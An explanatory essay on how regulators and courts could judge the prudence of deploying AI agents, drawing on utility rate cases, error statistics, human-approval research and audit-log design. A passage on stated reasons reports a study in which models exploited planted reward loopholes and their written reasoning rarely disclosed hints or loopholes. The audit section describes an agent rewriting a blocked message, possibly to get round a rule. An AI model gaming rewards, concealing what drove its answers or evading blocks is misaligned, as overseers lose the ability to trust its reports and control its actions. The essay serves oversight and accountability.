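The city of Cincinnati argued that Cincinnati Gas & Electric, one of the owners, should have added a cheaper coal unit at East Bend, Kentucky. The court treated the conversion as a new decision and judged it by what the owners knew in 1984. They expected to need 1,300 megawatts by 1991. The city's witness thought the company could finance the East Bend unit by then, but had not considered the engineering, legal or contractual obstacles. The company's witness said the unit would take until at least 1995. The city replied that the company could have bought power in the meantime, but its witness on that point admitted relying on hindsight. Leaving the joint venture could also have led to years of litigation. The court therefore upheld the finding that the conversion was prudent, despite the plant's troubled history.

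The commission called the company's decision-making "less than adequate" and lowered its rate of return. A regulator can therefore penalize a company financially for a poor decision process even when it accepts the resulting choice.

For a deployed AI system, the equivalent question is whether continuing to use it is reasonable compared with the alternatives available that day, regardless of money already spent. The duty to reconsider is usually more demanding than it was for Zimmer, because a company can often suspend an agent in minutes and go back to using clerks. Htin similarly argues that developers have less excuse for leaving a known fault in place, because they can send out a software update far more cheaply than a carmaker can recall cars.

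A favourable review also covers only the period reviewed. Ohio's commission approved the coal plants' must-run policy for 2018 and 2019 but told the owners to reconsider it. In the later case about 2020, the owners' adaptation to the pandemic helped them. Among other changes, the operator scheduled extra maintenance outages to limit losses, according to Court News Ohio's *Utilities Can Charge Customers for Joint Operations of Older Power Plants*.

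### When small errors add up to a reason to stop

The evidence for stopping an AI system may appear only in the totals. If a system has a documented error rate of 1 percent, 10,000 decisions should produce about 100 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from 100, is:

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

The count should therefore fall between roughly 80 and 120 about 95 percent of the time. A count of 160 is six standard deviations above the expected value, and a system with a true error rate of 1 percent has a less than one in 10 million chance of producing that many errors. The total therefore shows that something has changed, even though no single error does.

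A reviewer can use the same calculation to work out when the company should have noticed. The table assumes the agent has a steady error rate of 1.6 percent.

| Decisions so far | Errors expected at 1% | Standard deviation | Errors found | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 16 | 1.9 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 5.0 | 40 | 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 7.0 | 80 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 160 | 6.0 |

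At the end of August, the supervisor had seen 16 errors in 1,000 decisions. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 5 percent of the time, so it was reasonable to keep watching. If the count reached 40 in 2,500 by the end of September, chance alone would produce at least that many only about 0.3 percent of the time. Letting the agent continue unchanged into October would then be a new decision, and probably an imprudent one, even though the dialysis machine had not yet stopped.

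Breaking down the errors by certificate type might have revealed the problem sooner. Suppose one account in 20 has a handwritten certificate, and the agent makes errors on about 13 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The first 1,000 decisions would include 50 with handwritten certificates, and the agent would get about six of them wrong, when the company should have expected one error at most. Anyone who knew of the developer's warning had a reason to count those cases separately. The supervisor did not know of it, and whoever received the warning is at fault for that.

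The company could return the agent's error rate to 1 percent without shutting it down completely, by no longer giving it handwritten certificates. Even without knowing the cause, the company might reasonably keep the agent running for a short time if clerks working alone make errors in 3 percent of cases, because switching back to them would harm more customers.

Errors are not always independent. If each corrupted file affects 25 accounts, 10,000 decisions should produce about four bad batches, and the standard deviation rises from 10 errors to about 50. A total of 160 errors would then not be unusual, although the company should still fix any corrupted file it finds. The count may also rise because the company has started checking more carefully for errors. If managers treated every such rise as proof that the system had got worse, they would have a reason not to look.

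### Whose conduct to use for comparison

After choosing which decision to judge, a reviewer needs a standard to compare it with. Suppose careful clerks working without AI misread 20 of every 1,000 typed certificates. Clerks who use an AI system and check its answers misread four, the best comparable agents misread six, and the company's agent misreads 10. The company's agent does well compared with a reasonable person without AI, but badly compared with a reasonable professional using AI or a comparable AI system.

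Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that developers should aim to make AI systems behave at least as reasonably as people do in the same situation. This gives judges and juries a familiar standard. It requires reasonable rather than average conduct, so texting at the wheel would violate it even if the average driver sometimes does it.

Rane also argues that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. People can anticipate and work around mistakes that a human might make, such as confusing a 1 with a 7. Making half as many errors as the clerks would not make an agent acceptable if it occasionally disconnected a hospital. The human standard is therefore useful as a minimum, but if it were the only standard, a company could keep using an agent that made 10 errors when an equally affordable one made 6.

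Comparing an agent with other AI systems solves that problem, but it works badly if all the systems on the market are careless. The professional standard suits people who work with AI, such as the clerk or a doctor. Trust law offers a precedent for raising that standard. Burns and colleagues cite a 1948 New Jersey case in which the court held a corporate trustee to the higher level of investment skill it had advertised. A company that advertises AI expertise could expect similar treatment.

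The best comparison depends on the decision. The clerk should be compared with a competent clerk who has the same tools and time, and the company with a careful company choosing from the systems then on sale. The agent's conduct should meet the minimum standard expected of a human and compare well with that of similar systems.

### Whether an agent can be held to a standard at all

Rane relies on *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837. Menlove built a haystack next to his neighbour's land and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed the neighbour's property. Menlove pleaded that he was not intelligent enough to understand the danger, but the court still held him to the standard of a reasonable person. Rane concludes that an AI model's known tendency to behave erratically cannot excuse the model or the people responsible for it.

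The comparison fails in one respect, because Menlove had to pay damages, while an AI agent has no money to lose and a court can't usefully punish it. A standard of conduct normally measures what someone did and also gives people a reason to take care, since they will suffer if they fall short. For an agent, it works only as a measure. A reviewer can compare the agent's reading of a certificate with a careful clerk's, but fining the agent would achieve nothing unless the company paid.

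A finding that an agent behaved unreasonably is therefore best used as evidence about the people who built it, chose it and gave it power. They can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, and they have money at stake. The 1934 American legal summary that Rane quotes exempts children from the ordinary standard of care, but an adult who let a child disconnect people's electricity would have to answer for that choice. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held an airline liable for false information its chatbot had given customers.

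An agent also lacks an agreed equivalent of intention. Criminal liability often depends on whether someone acted knowingly or recklessly, and Rane doubts that anyone can yet say what intent would mean for a model. This matters more under rules that protect decisions made in good faith than in a prudence review, which mainly compares conduct with what a reasonable manager would have done. A reviewer can look for good faith in the managers, but the term has no settled meaning for an agent.

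### How much benefit of the doubt to give

Reviewers can apply the same comparison strictly or leniently. Under the lenient rational-basis test, which New York's commission accepted in 1964 and rejected in 1982, the electric company would pass by showing that the agent cost less than clerks. It would fail the stricter prudence test, because a reasonable manager could not have let the agent read handwritten certificates without testing it first.

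The business judgment rule for company directors lies between them. Langenbucher (2024) explains in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that American courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest have met their duty of care. Directors must inform themselves, but they need not collect every available fact and may rely on experience and intuition. German law puts the burden of proof on the directors, and German courts expect them to gather more information. Neither country gives directors this freedom over legal compliance, where they must investigate the risks and the law thoroughly.

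Delaware's company law also protects directors who rely in good faith on staff, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care and whom the directors reasonably believe to be competent. In a leading German case, an executive board followed a law firm's advice about raising capital, and the plan turned out to be illegal. The court rejected the board's defence, holding that directors must check for themselves whether an expert's opinion is plausible.

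Langenbucher argues that these rules assume a conversation in which a director can ask an expert why a share offering should succeed and judge the explanation. An AI system may base its forecast on patterns such as the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. If it can't show which factors it used, the director has little to question. Even if it lists them, the list may look convincing while the error lies elsewhere. Following an AI system therefore differs from both using a calculator and consulting an expert.

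Langenbucher suggests that directors' duties should depend on how far a decision is a business judgment and how much of its core they hand over to the AI. A board that pursues a new antibiotic because an AI system suggested it still makes its own decision, since it can treat the chance of error as one more business risk. It is less clear that a board makes its own decision when it has doubts about a candidate for director but appoints the person because an AI system recommends it, and Langenbucher leaves such cases open.

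The business judgment rule is a poor fit for the case of the disconnected customer. Courts are lenient with directors partly because shareholders want them to take risks and can sell their shares. The customer chose neither the company nor the agent. Trust law draws the same distinction. In an 1890 case quoted by Burns and colleagues, a Massachusetts court said that a wealthy person may wisely take risks with a small part of a fortune that a trustee may not take with someone else's money. The business judgment rule is appropriate if an AI system's bad advice about buying a warehouse costs only the company's own investors, but the prudence test is better for decisions that put outsiders at risk.

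### Common practice and higher stakes

The company might reply that every other utility gives its agents the same permissions. The judge who rejected that kind of defence in 1984 also said the public may demand superior tools for building a nuclear plant. The judge apparently wrote this in the Pilgrim II case. The commissioners later reversed the result, so the ruling carries limited weight by itself, but it is consistent with Hand's decision about the tugs without working radios.

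California's commission went further and penalised Pacific Gas and Electric $14.4 million for doing too little to obtain power from cogeneration, which produces electricity and useful heat together. The commission relied partly on a computer model that an environmental group had introduced. Burns and colleagues took the case as a warning that utilities must keep up with better planning tools. Holding the company to that standard is fair only if it could reasonably have used such a model when it made its plans.

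Common practice can still be evidence that a decision was reasonable. In the Ohio case covering 2018 and 2019, Fischer noted the commission's finding that must-run operation was "typical and common" for coal plants. There was also an engineering reason for the practice. A company that defends its agent's permissions by pointing to other utilities should be able to explain why the practice makes sense for its own customers.

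Higher stakes call for more care. In 1979 New York's commission demanded a high degree of planning and supervision for nuclear construction because of the danger to health and the cost of mistakes. The same reasoning applies to different tasks within a single AI system. A $2 check on each payment reminder is not worthwhile if the agent wrongly sends 1 percent of them and each mistake costs $5, because the expected loss is only 5 cents per reminder. The same check is worthwhile for handwritten medical certificates if the agent misreads 13 percent of them and a mistake causes $10,000 of harm on average, because the expected loss is then $1,300 per certificate.

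### Following or overriding an AI's advice

Many companies rely on a person's approval as the main check on an AI system. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) reviews experiments that give reasons for caution. In one from 2021, doctors diagnosing from medical images were right about 77 percent of the time without AI advice, 90 percent with correct advice and 55 percent with incorrect advice. If those rates held in practice, the advice would have to be correct more than about 63 percent of the time to improve the doctors' overall accuracy.

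In a 2022 experiment, people matched items of equal length, an easy task that those working alone got right about 98 percent of the time. Participants given a wrong answer followed it in about 27 percent of tasks when it was presented as coming from an AI system, compared with 19 percent when the same advice was presented as coming from people.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem can grow with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises experiments in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think. These people were then worse at noticing the systems' later mistakes, even obvious ones. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Spatola also found that human experts influenced people more than algorithms did, the opposite of the 2022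 result. Mayrhofer cites another study, on teacher hiring, that found no sign of excessive trust in AI. How much people defer probably depends on the task and on how reliable they expect the system to be.

People can also trust AI too little. In another experiment that Mayrhofer describes, participants who had seen a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human adviser, even after seeing the model do better. This can lower accuracy, as the figures for the doctors show. Always following an AI system that is right 95 percent of the time gives 95 percent accuracy. Doctors who accepted and rejected its advice at the same rates as in the experiment would be right in 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 55, or about 88 percent of cases.

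A reviewer should therefore judge the choice to follow or override the agent as they would any other decision, by looking at the reasons for it. A clerk who overrides the agent after reading "2027" on the certificate has a good reason, because the clerk has checked the fact in dispute, while an unrelated mistake the agent made last week is a weak reason on its own. Htin points out that social workers who use predictive systems often face blame either way. If they override the system and a child is hurt, critics say they ignored the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, critics say they enforced its bias. Under the prudence test, both choices can be reasonable on the same evidence.

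### What a company owes the person who approves

Mayrhofer asks what the law can demand of the company that arranges this work. Under German law, it must take precautions that are both possible and reasonable. It has to select, instruct and supervise its staff and its AI systems, and also organise how they work together. The experiments suggest several possible precautions:

- having people write down their own view before they see the AI's advice
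- giving them advice from a second AI system
- training them to question both the AI's judgment and their own
- telling them how well the system performs and why their task matters

Some effective measures are unlawful or unacceptable. For example, a company might increase trust in good advice by inventing explanations for it or pretending that a person gave it, but Mayrhofer says the law generally doesn't require such deception and may forbid it.

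Whether a precaution is reasonable depends on its burden and benefit. Mayrhofer would ask more of wealthy market leaders than of start-ups, and more when a mistranslation could affect how people use a medicine than when it would spoil a Christmas card. A human check is also more useful when the person and the AI judge in different ways, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. Some precautions have drawbacks, as when experience helps people understand a system but can also make them complacent. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce excessive trust only when checking them is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to check.

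The clerk in the example had no real chance to catch the error. The fault was the company's, and fixing it would have taken little time. The agent's first 2,500 decisions included about 125 handwritten certificates. At three minutes each, a clerk could have read them all in just over six hours, which could have prevented about 16 mistakes.

Htin calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure a "liability sponge", and gives the example of the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and the driver was streaming a television programme at the time. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people predictably lose attention when they watch a system that rarely fails.

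That argument counts strongly against Uber, but it doesn't fully excuse the driver, who chose to watch the programme. Both may have been at fault, and a reviewer can ask separately whether an attentive driver could have stopped in time and whether Uber should have expected its drivers' attention to lapse and planned for it.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have given human approval too much weight. It would have eased the burden of proof for people harmed by AI, but it appeared to exclude cases in which a person had considered the AI's advice before acting. Mayrhofer objects that the person's influence may be illusory, and that victims still have trouble finding out whether anyone breached a duty. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

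Managers also cannot escape responsibility by delegating the work. Burns and colleagues cite a 1957 New Jersey case in which a woman administering an estate left her duties to a lawyer and did not supervise him. The court held her responsible and refused to lower the standard even though she lacked the ability to meet it. She had taken on the role, whereas a clerk often has no say in how the company designs the work. Even so, a clerk who realises that the checks are impossible should normally tell someone, and managers who receive such a complaint know that their safeguard is failing.

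Spatola recommends testing whether people still detect a system's failures after using it repeatedly, which a company can do without waiting for a complaint. The electric company could insert 100 deliberately wrong recommendations into the clerks' normal work and cancel any resulting disconnections before they took effect. If the clerks caught 90, their approval would be a real safeguard, but if they caught only five, the company could no longer reasonably rely on it to justify the powers it had given the agent.

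## The records needed to show what was known

The clerk who approved the disconnection had 30 seconds and saw only the agent's summary. A commission could excuse the clerk for those reasons only if someone had kept evidence of both facts. When people make a decision, investigators can often reconstruct it from letters, minutes and interviews, as New York's regulators did for Shoreham. An AI agent has no memory of the event for investigators to draw on, and much of the information it received may be lost when the task ends. The company therefore needs a decision record, which is evidence kept from the time of a decision that shows its inputs, options, reasons and approvals.

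### What the record should contain

Suppose an electric company lets an AI agent buy power without asking anyone. At 4:10 on a hot afternoon, the agent buys 500 megawatt-hours at $400 each, or $200,000, to avoid a shortage that would cost customers $1 million. At 4:25 a broken-down power station unexpectedly returns to service, and by evening power sells for $60 per megawatt-hour. Two years later, a commission has to decide whether customers should pay for the purchase.

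| Item in the record | What the commission could not settle without it |
|---|---|
| Time of each step | Whether news of the power station reached the company before the purchase |
| Model version and settings | Which system to test, and which rival systems to compare it with |
| Instructions | Whether the company had told the agent to avoid shortages at any price |
| Retrieved documents as they then stood | What the weather forecast was at 4:10, since the forecaster has overwritten the page |
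| Tool results | Whether the price feed gave $400 or the agent misread it |
| Alternatives considered | Whether the agent looked into paying factories to use less power |
| Confidence | How likely a shortage seemed |
| Permissions | Whether the agent was allowed to spend $200,000, and who had set the limit |
| Human approvals | Who approved the purchase or the spending limit, what they saw and how long they took |

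The verdict on this purchase could depend on the confidence figure. Spending $200,000 to avoid a $1 million loss is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is above 20 percent, so the purchase was sound at 60 percent and wasteful at 5 percent. The company should also record where the figure came from. A reviewer can check a forecasting program's 60 percent against its past forecasts, but a language model may write "60 percent" without having calculated anything.

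*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a similar list. A company would record an agent's goals, permissions and settings at the start, then its actions, sources and tool use, and every occasion when a person approved or overrode it. The paper illustrates the idea with an agent that answers customers' emails, but it does not test whether reviewers with such records reach better verdicts.

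Limited storage is rarely a good excuse for keeping less. If each record were a megabyte, a million would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. Privacy is a more serious objection, because a full record of the disconnection would include a patient's medical certificate. The company can limit who sees the certificate and delete it once the time for a review has passed, but without the scan a reviewer can't judge whether the handwriting was legible.

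### Why running the model again is not enough

A company without a record might offer to give the model the same task again. The result may differ even if the task is identical, because language models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Operators can turn off most of this randomness, but tiny rounding differences, which can depend on the hardware and on what else the computer is processing, may still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. All the text after that word can then change too.

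These differences compound when an agent works in many steps. If each of 50 steps has a 98 percent chance of coming out the same way, the whole sequence has a 36 percent chance of doing so (0.98^50).

The agent's surroundings will also have changed. The developer may have withdrawn the model, or altered it without changing its name. The contents of websites and databases will be different, the agent may have overwritten its notes from earlier tasks, and nobody can recreate the power market as it was that afternoon.

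With a good record, an investigator can run a fairer experiment by giving the same version of the model the saved documents and tool results instead of live ones. The investigator can repeat this many times, as in the test of whether an AI system would have found a flaw in a project. These runs show how often the system buys the power, but the investigator still needs the record to find out what it did at 4:10.

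### Five conditions for auditing an agent

Keeping a lot of data does not guarantee that anyone can reach a verdict from it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that they think an audit of an AI agent needs:

- Action recoverability: an auditor can reconstruct each important action in detail. An entry showing that the agent queried a database is little use without the query and the result.
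- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers as well as the final action.
- Policy checkability: it contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent broke a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: an auditor can trace the action back through the tools, agents and people involved.
- Evidence integrity: an auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the record.

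Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the rule. They also prove a simple result about policy checkability. If a rule depends on a fact that the log never records, no one can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a log with no field for approvals would not show whether anyone had authorised a purchase, even if it had ten million entries.

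One ranking of evidence integrity has four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing one entry invalidates every hash that follows. At the highest, the system also signs entries digitally, which lets an outsider verify them.

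Nian and colleagues describe three kinds of mechanism for meeting the conditions. Developers can scan an agent's code for gaps before release, enforce rules and create records while the agent runs, and recover missing information afterwards. None is enough alone, because a scan can't show what an agent will do and nobody can recover a detail that left no trace.

A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. These findings are only indirect evidence of poor records, but an agent that outsiders can hijack is unlikely to leave a trustworthy log.

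For the second class they used Aegis, a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out and writes a signed, hash-linked record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless actions. It typically added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds, less than 1 percent of the one to 30 seconds that a model usually takes to respond. It recorded which agent had acted but not the full chain of agents through which the task had been delegated.

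In the third test, four to six agents wrote text together, with no log of who wrote what. The researchers had planted a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which let them attribute 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, the reported accuracy was only 22 to 24 percent. That beat the 0 to 4 percent of other methods, but it is far too low to support a finding against anyone. The method also works only if someone planted the pattern beforehand, and it can't show whether an agent obeyed a rule.

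The same research group developed all three tools, and it acknowledges that it has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. The delay measured for Aegis is still useful to a commission because it weakens the excuse that proper logging would make an agent too slow.

### The grants that ChatGPT helped to cancel

A federal court in New York has reconstructed a large set of decisions from ChatGPT prompts and outputs. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), the court ruled on the government's cancellation of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the endowment had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. In spring 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's executive office, decided which grants to cancel.

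The endowment's staff had already rated the grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the new administration opposed. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then used ChatGPT to search for such links in grants that the staff had marked as having none. Fox entered each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters.

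The saved prompts and outputs, together with testimony, showed how little information the decisions were based on. Fox had not defined DEI for the model and did not know what definition it applied. Neither employee had read the grant applications. ChatGPT labelled as DEI-related a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a project to digitise old books with movable flaps. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, whose name was on the cancellation notices, testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used. He had asked Fox to keep any grant whose explanation showed no connection with DEI, but the two employees refused.

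The court nearly had to judge the case without this evidence. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, and none showed who had selected the grants, what criteria they had used, or that anyone had used AI. In December 2025 McMahon held that the record was incomplete, ordered the government to add to it, and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched for them in good faith and that the court had been misled about the first set.

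The late evidence helped the plaintiffs win their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority. Before they had it, McMahon found that they had not shown they were likely to prove that claim. In May 2026 McMahon ruled for them on it, and on free speech and equal protection. The court also permanently barred the government from giving the cancellations any effect, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

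The government had argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes McMahon's reply that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". Sidley advises companies to expect opponents in a lawsuit to obtain their prompts and outputs, and to include both in their rules on keeping evidence.

The ruling concerned constitutional rights, not prudence, and the two kinds of review treat missing reasons differently. A federal court judges an agency's action only by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, while a utility commission can be more forgiving.

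### Winning without records in Texas

Southwestern Electric Power Company (SWEPCO) kept no record of how it decided to finish the Turk coal plant, and customers still had to pay for it. As Bland explains in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers* (2021), the state's commission approved the plant in 2008. Gas prices then fell and the economy weakened. SWEPCO completed the plant in 2012 and asked to include its cost in the rates.

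A panel of administrative law judges found that SWEPCO had not monitored whether the plant still made economic sense and should have stopped building it by June 2010. The panel proposed disallowing $171 million. The commission agreed that SWEPCO had failed to monitor the project and said the company therefore faced a "heavy burden". But it decided that a reasonable manager could have finished the plant.

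A state appeals court reversed the decision. The commission had cited an earlier case in which a court suggested that a utility without records could prove prudence through "independent, retrospective analyses". The appeals court took that phrase to mean analysis by outside experts, but SWEPCO had offered only its own employees' testimony.

The Texas Supreme Court disagreed. Bland explained that "independent" meant the commission must examine the decision for itself instead of deferring to the utility, and that "retrospective" meant looking at the past. A commission may demand outside experts when records are missing, but this one had not done so. Employees' testimony may be less persuasive than records from the time, but the commission could consider it.

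The company had plenty of other evidence about June 2010. Engineering work was 93 percent complete and construction 39 percent. Only $249 million of a projected $1.25 billion remained uncommitted, and cancelling could have cost more than that. Gas had cost $2.18 per unit in 1998, $9.84 in 2008 and about $6 in 2010, so a coal plant offered some protection against another rise. The company also expected to be 1,200 megawatts short of capacity by 2012 if it added nothing.

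SWEPCO also stressed the $469 million it had spent by March 2009, which was gone whatever it decided. The unfinished contracts and the need for power were better reasons to continue, because they affected what would happen next.

SWEPCO could win because contracts, price histories and forecasts preserved the facts needed to judge its choice. The ruling does not let a company rely on good results alone. In the earlier case, the court upheld a disallowance against a utility that could show only that its decision benefited customers.

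### Who should lose when an AI log is missing

The Texas approach works less well for many AI-agent decisions. SWEPCO's managers could testify about 2010, but an agent asked to explain an old purchase will write a new explanation from whatever material someone gives it. The log may also be the only record of some facts, such as the contents of a web page at 4:10 or a message from another agent.

A strict commission could rule against any company that has no log. This would encourage companies to keep good records, but it would also punish a company that lost its log to a disk failure, even when market data showed that the purchase was sensible. If a commission ignored the missing log altogether, careless companies would have a reason not to keep one. Suppose a log would prove that a $1 million cost was imprudent, and that without it the company would win half the time. Having no log would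 then save the company $500,000 on average.

A better rule is to treat an unexplained gap in the log as enough to overcome the presumption of prudence, but not as proof of imprudence. The challengers can't produce evidence that only the company could have kept, so the company should have to justify the decision by other means. In Ohio it would have to justify the decision anyway. For the afternoon power purchase, it could use archived prices and weather forecasts, and the grid operator's records. If these left the commission undecided, the company would lose.

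The reason the logs are missing should affect how much other evidence the commission demands. A company that deleted its logs on a sensible schedule, before anyone questioned the decision, deserves more trust than one that never switched logging on. If a company deliberately deleted a log after a dispute began, the commission can reasonably assume that the contents were damaging. A commission can also criticise the decision to run an agent without logs, even if buying the agent was reasonable, just as Ohio's commission lowered a utility's rate of return for poor decision-making over Zimmer.

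When the developer holds the log and refuses to release it, the company should bear the loss rather than its customers, because it chose the developer and could have insisted on access in the contract. The company may then be able to recover the money from the developer. An injured person who sues the developer directly has an even stronger claim to the log, because they had no part in negotiating that contract.

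### Stated reasons that did not drive the output

Even a complete log can mislead a reviewer who accepts an AI system's explanation without question. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text may omit something that changed the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. They also trained models in settings where a planted loophole earned a high score. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99 percent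 of cases, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

Companies have since replaced both models, and the hints were artificial, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for a system running in late 2026. But they do show how much a reviewer could miss. If an irrelevant note changed an agent's decision in 400 cases and the agent mentioned the note in its reasoning in 25 percent of them, a reviewer who read only the reasoning would find 100 cases and miss 300.

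Saved inputs allow a better test of what influenced the agent. An investigator can run the same version 100 times with the weather forecast from the afternoon of the purchase and 100 times without it. If the agent buys the power 95 times with the forecast and 20 times without it, the forecast influenced the agent, whether or not its written reasons mention it. The test can miss a factor nobody thinks to remove, and it becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the model. A company that depends on an agent for costly decisions should therefore ask its supplier how long each version will stay available for testing.

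How much it matters whether the agent's stated reasons were the real ones depends on the type of review. A purchase that was sensible on the facts can pass a prudence review even if they were not, but in a discrimination case the real reason may decide the case. Written reasons are also useful in AI-assisted decisions because they show what the person who approved the decision had read. The summary of the medical certificate may be poor evidence of why the agent misread the date, but it is good evidence of what the clerk knew.

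### Justifications that nobody relied on

People can also use AI to write convincing reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Fox testified that the aim of using ChatGPT was to bring out reasons for linking a grant to DEI. McMahon suggested that the model might have inferred what the two employees wanted and produced reasons to match. The judge had no direct evidence of this, but many of the explanations were weak enough to make it plausible.

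Poor explanations like these are easy to spot. A well-written memo is harder to judge, because until recently its existence was evidence of care. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 decisions were careless. Suppose managers wrote a detailed memo for 90 percent of the careful decisions and 20 percent of the careless ones. Then 810 careful decisions and 20 careless ones would have memos, so only 2.4 percent of the decisions with a memo would be careless. If an AI system writes an equally good memo for every decision, that figure rises to 10 percent, the same as for all decisions, and a reviewer learns nothing from a memo's existence.

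A company can guard against memos written after the outcome is known by timestamping each document when it is written. The company sends the document's hash to an independent service, which records the time. If anyone later alters the document, its hash will no longer match the recorded one. The company can keep the document itself private until a commission asks for it. A signed log kept entirely by the company gives weaker protection, because whoever controls the signing key might be able to rewrite the whole log.

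A timestamp can't show that anyone read the memo or believed it. A company could seal one memo in favour of a purchase and another against it, then produce whichever suited the result. Numbering every sealed document and giving the commission the complete list would expose the withheld memo.

Reviewers should therefore give more weight to records of what went into a decision and what people did than to well-written justifications. A log showing that a manager opened the forecast at 3:50, asked for a second price and cut the order from 800 to 500 megawatt-hours is harder to dismiss than ten pages of argument. Sidley notes that McMahon saw a warning sign in the absence of any case where a person had rejected one of ChatGPT's explanations and decided differently. An unbroken run of approvals can also mean that the system is very good, so it is more informative when combined with a test of whether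 staff reject deliberately wrong recommendations. Staff might start clicking through documents just to leave a trail, though faking a sensible change to an order takes more effort than generating a memo.

### What regulators require so far

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

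These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Leaseurope.

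Annex III includes safety components used in supplying electricity, gas and water. An AI system that controls protective equipment on the grid would probably count, while one that only forecasts demand probably would not. For most high-risk systems, the Act describes the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but does not require them to include alternatives or copies of retrieved documents. Keeping logs for only six months would also be far too short for a prudence review. Texas's commission, for example, issued its final order on the Turk plant in March 2014, almost four years after the date on which the panel thought construction should have stopped.

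American utility commissions are at an earlier stage. On 24 March 2026 Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson of the Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) opened a docket, or formal file, on using AI to deliver energy and water. The commissioner's letter went to regulated electric and gas companies and the larger water companies. According to Priest's *Power play*, it asked how they use AI or plan to. The commission's announcement mentions planning and forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and says there will be a workshop before the end of the year. It does not specify any records the companies must keep.

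EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an industry commentary, expects commissions to ask for such records eventually. It recommends that utilities log every model update as carefully as changes to the relays that protect the grid, and that they list all their AI systems, since many have more than their managers realise. It also argues that a utility can disclose an AI system's inputs, authority and performance without revealing how the model works. A commission can more easily fault a company for missing records if it published a list of required records before the dispute began, because the company will have known what to keep.

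## Whether an AI reviewer can ignore what happened later

Auditors have a practical reason to give some of their work to AI. If the electric company's agent has made 10,000 decisions about unpaid bills, a person who spends ten minutes on each file needs about 1,670 hours to review them all, most of a working year. An AI system that reads a file for five cents could review them all for $500. A full review also includes the careless decisions that happened to end well. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies already use language models to score the output of other AI systems, filter content and decide which drafts need another revision.

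The outcome of a decision may be available to an AI reviewer because it is in the prompt, for instance in an accident report left in the file, or because it was in the model's training data. The second can happen when articles about the outcome appeared before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. An auditor can remove the report, but there is not yet a reliable way to remove a fact from a trained model.

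Most small decisions never appear in a model's training data, since newspapers don't report a single household's disconnection. But the model may well have learned that gas prices collapsed or that a famous plant never opened, and those facts can make an old decision look foolish.

### When the model learned the outcome in training

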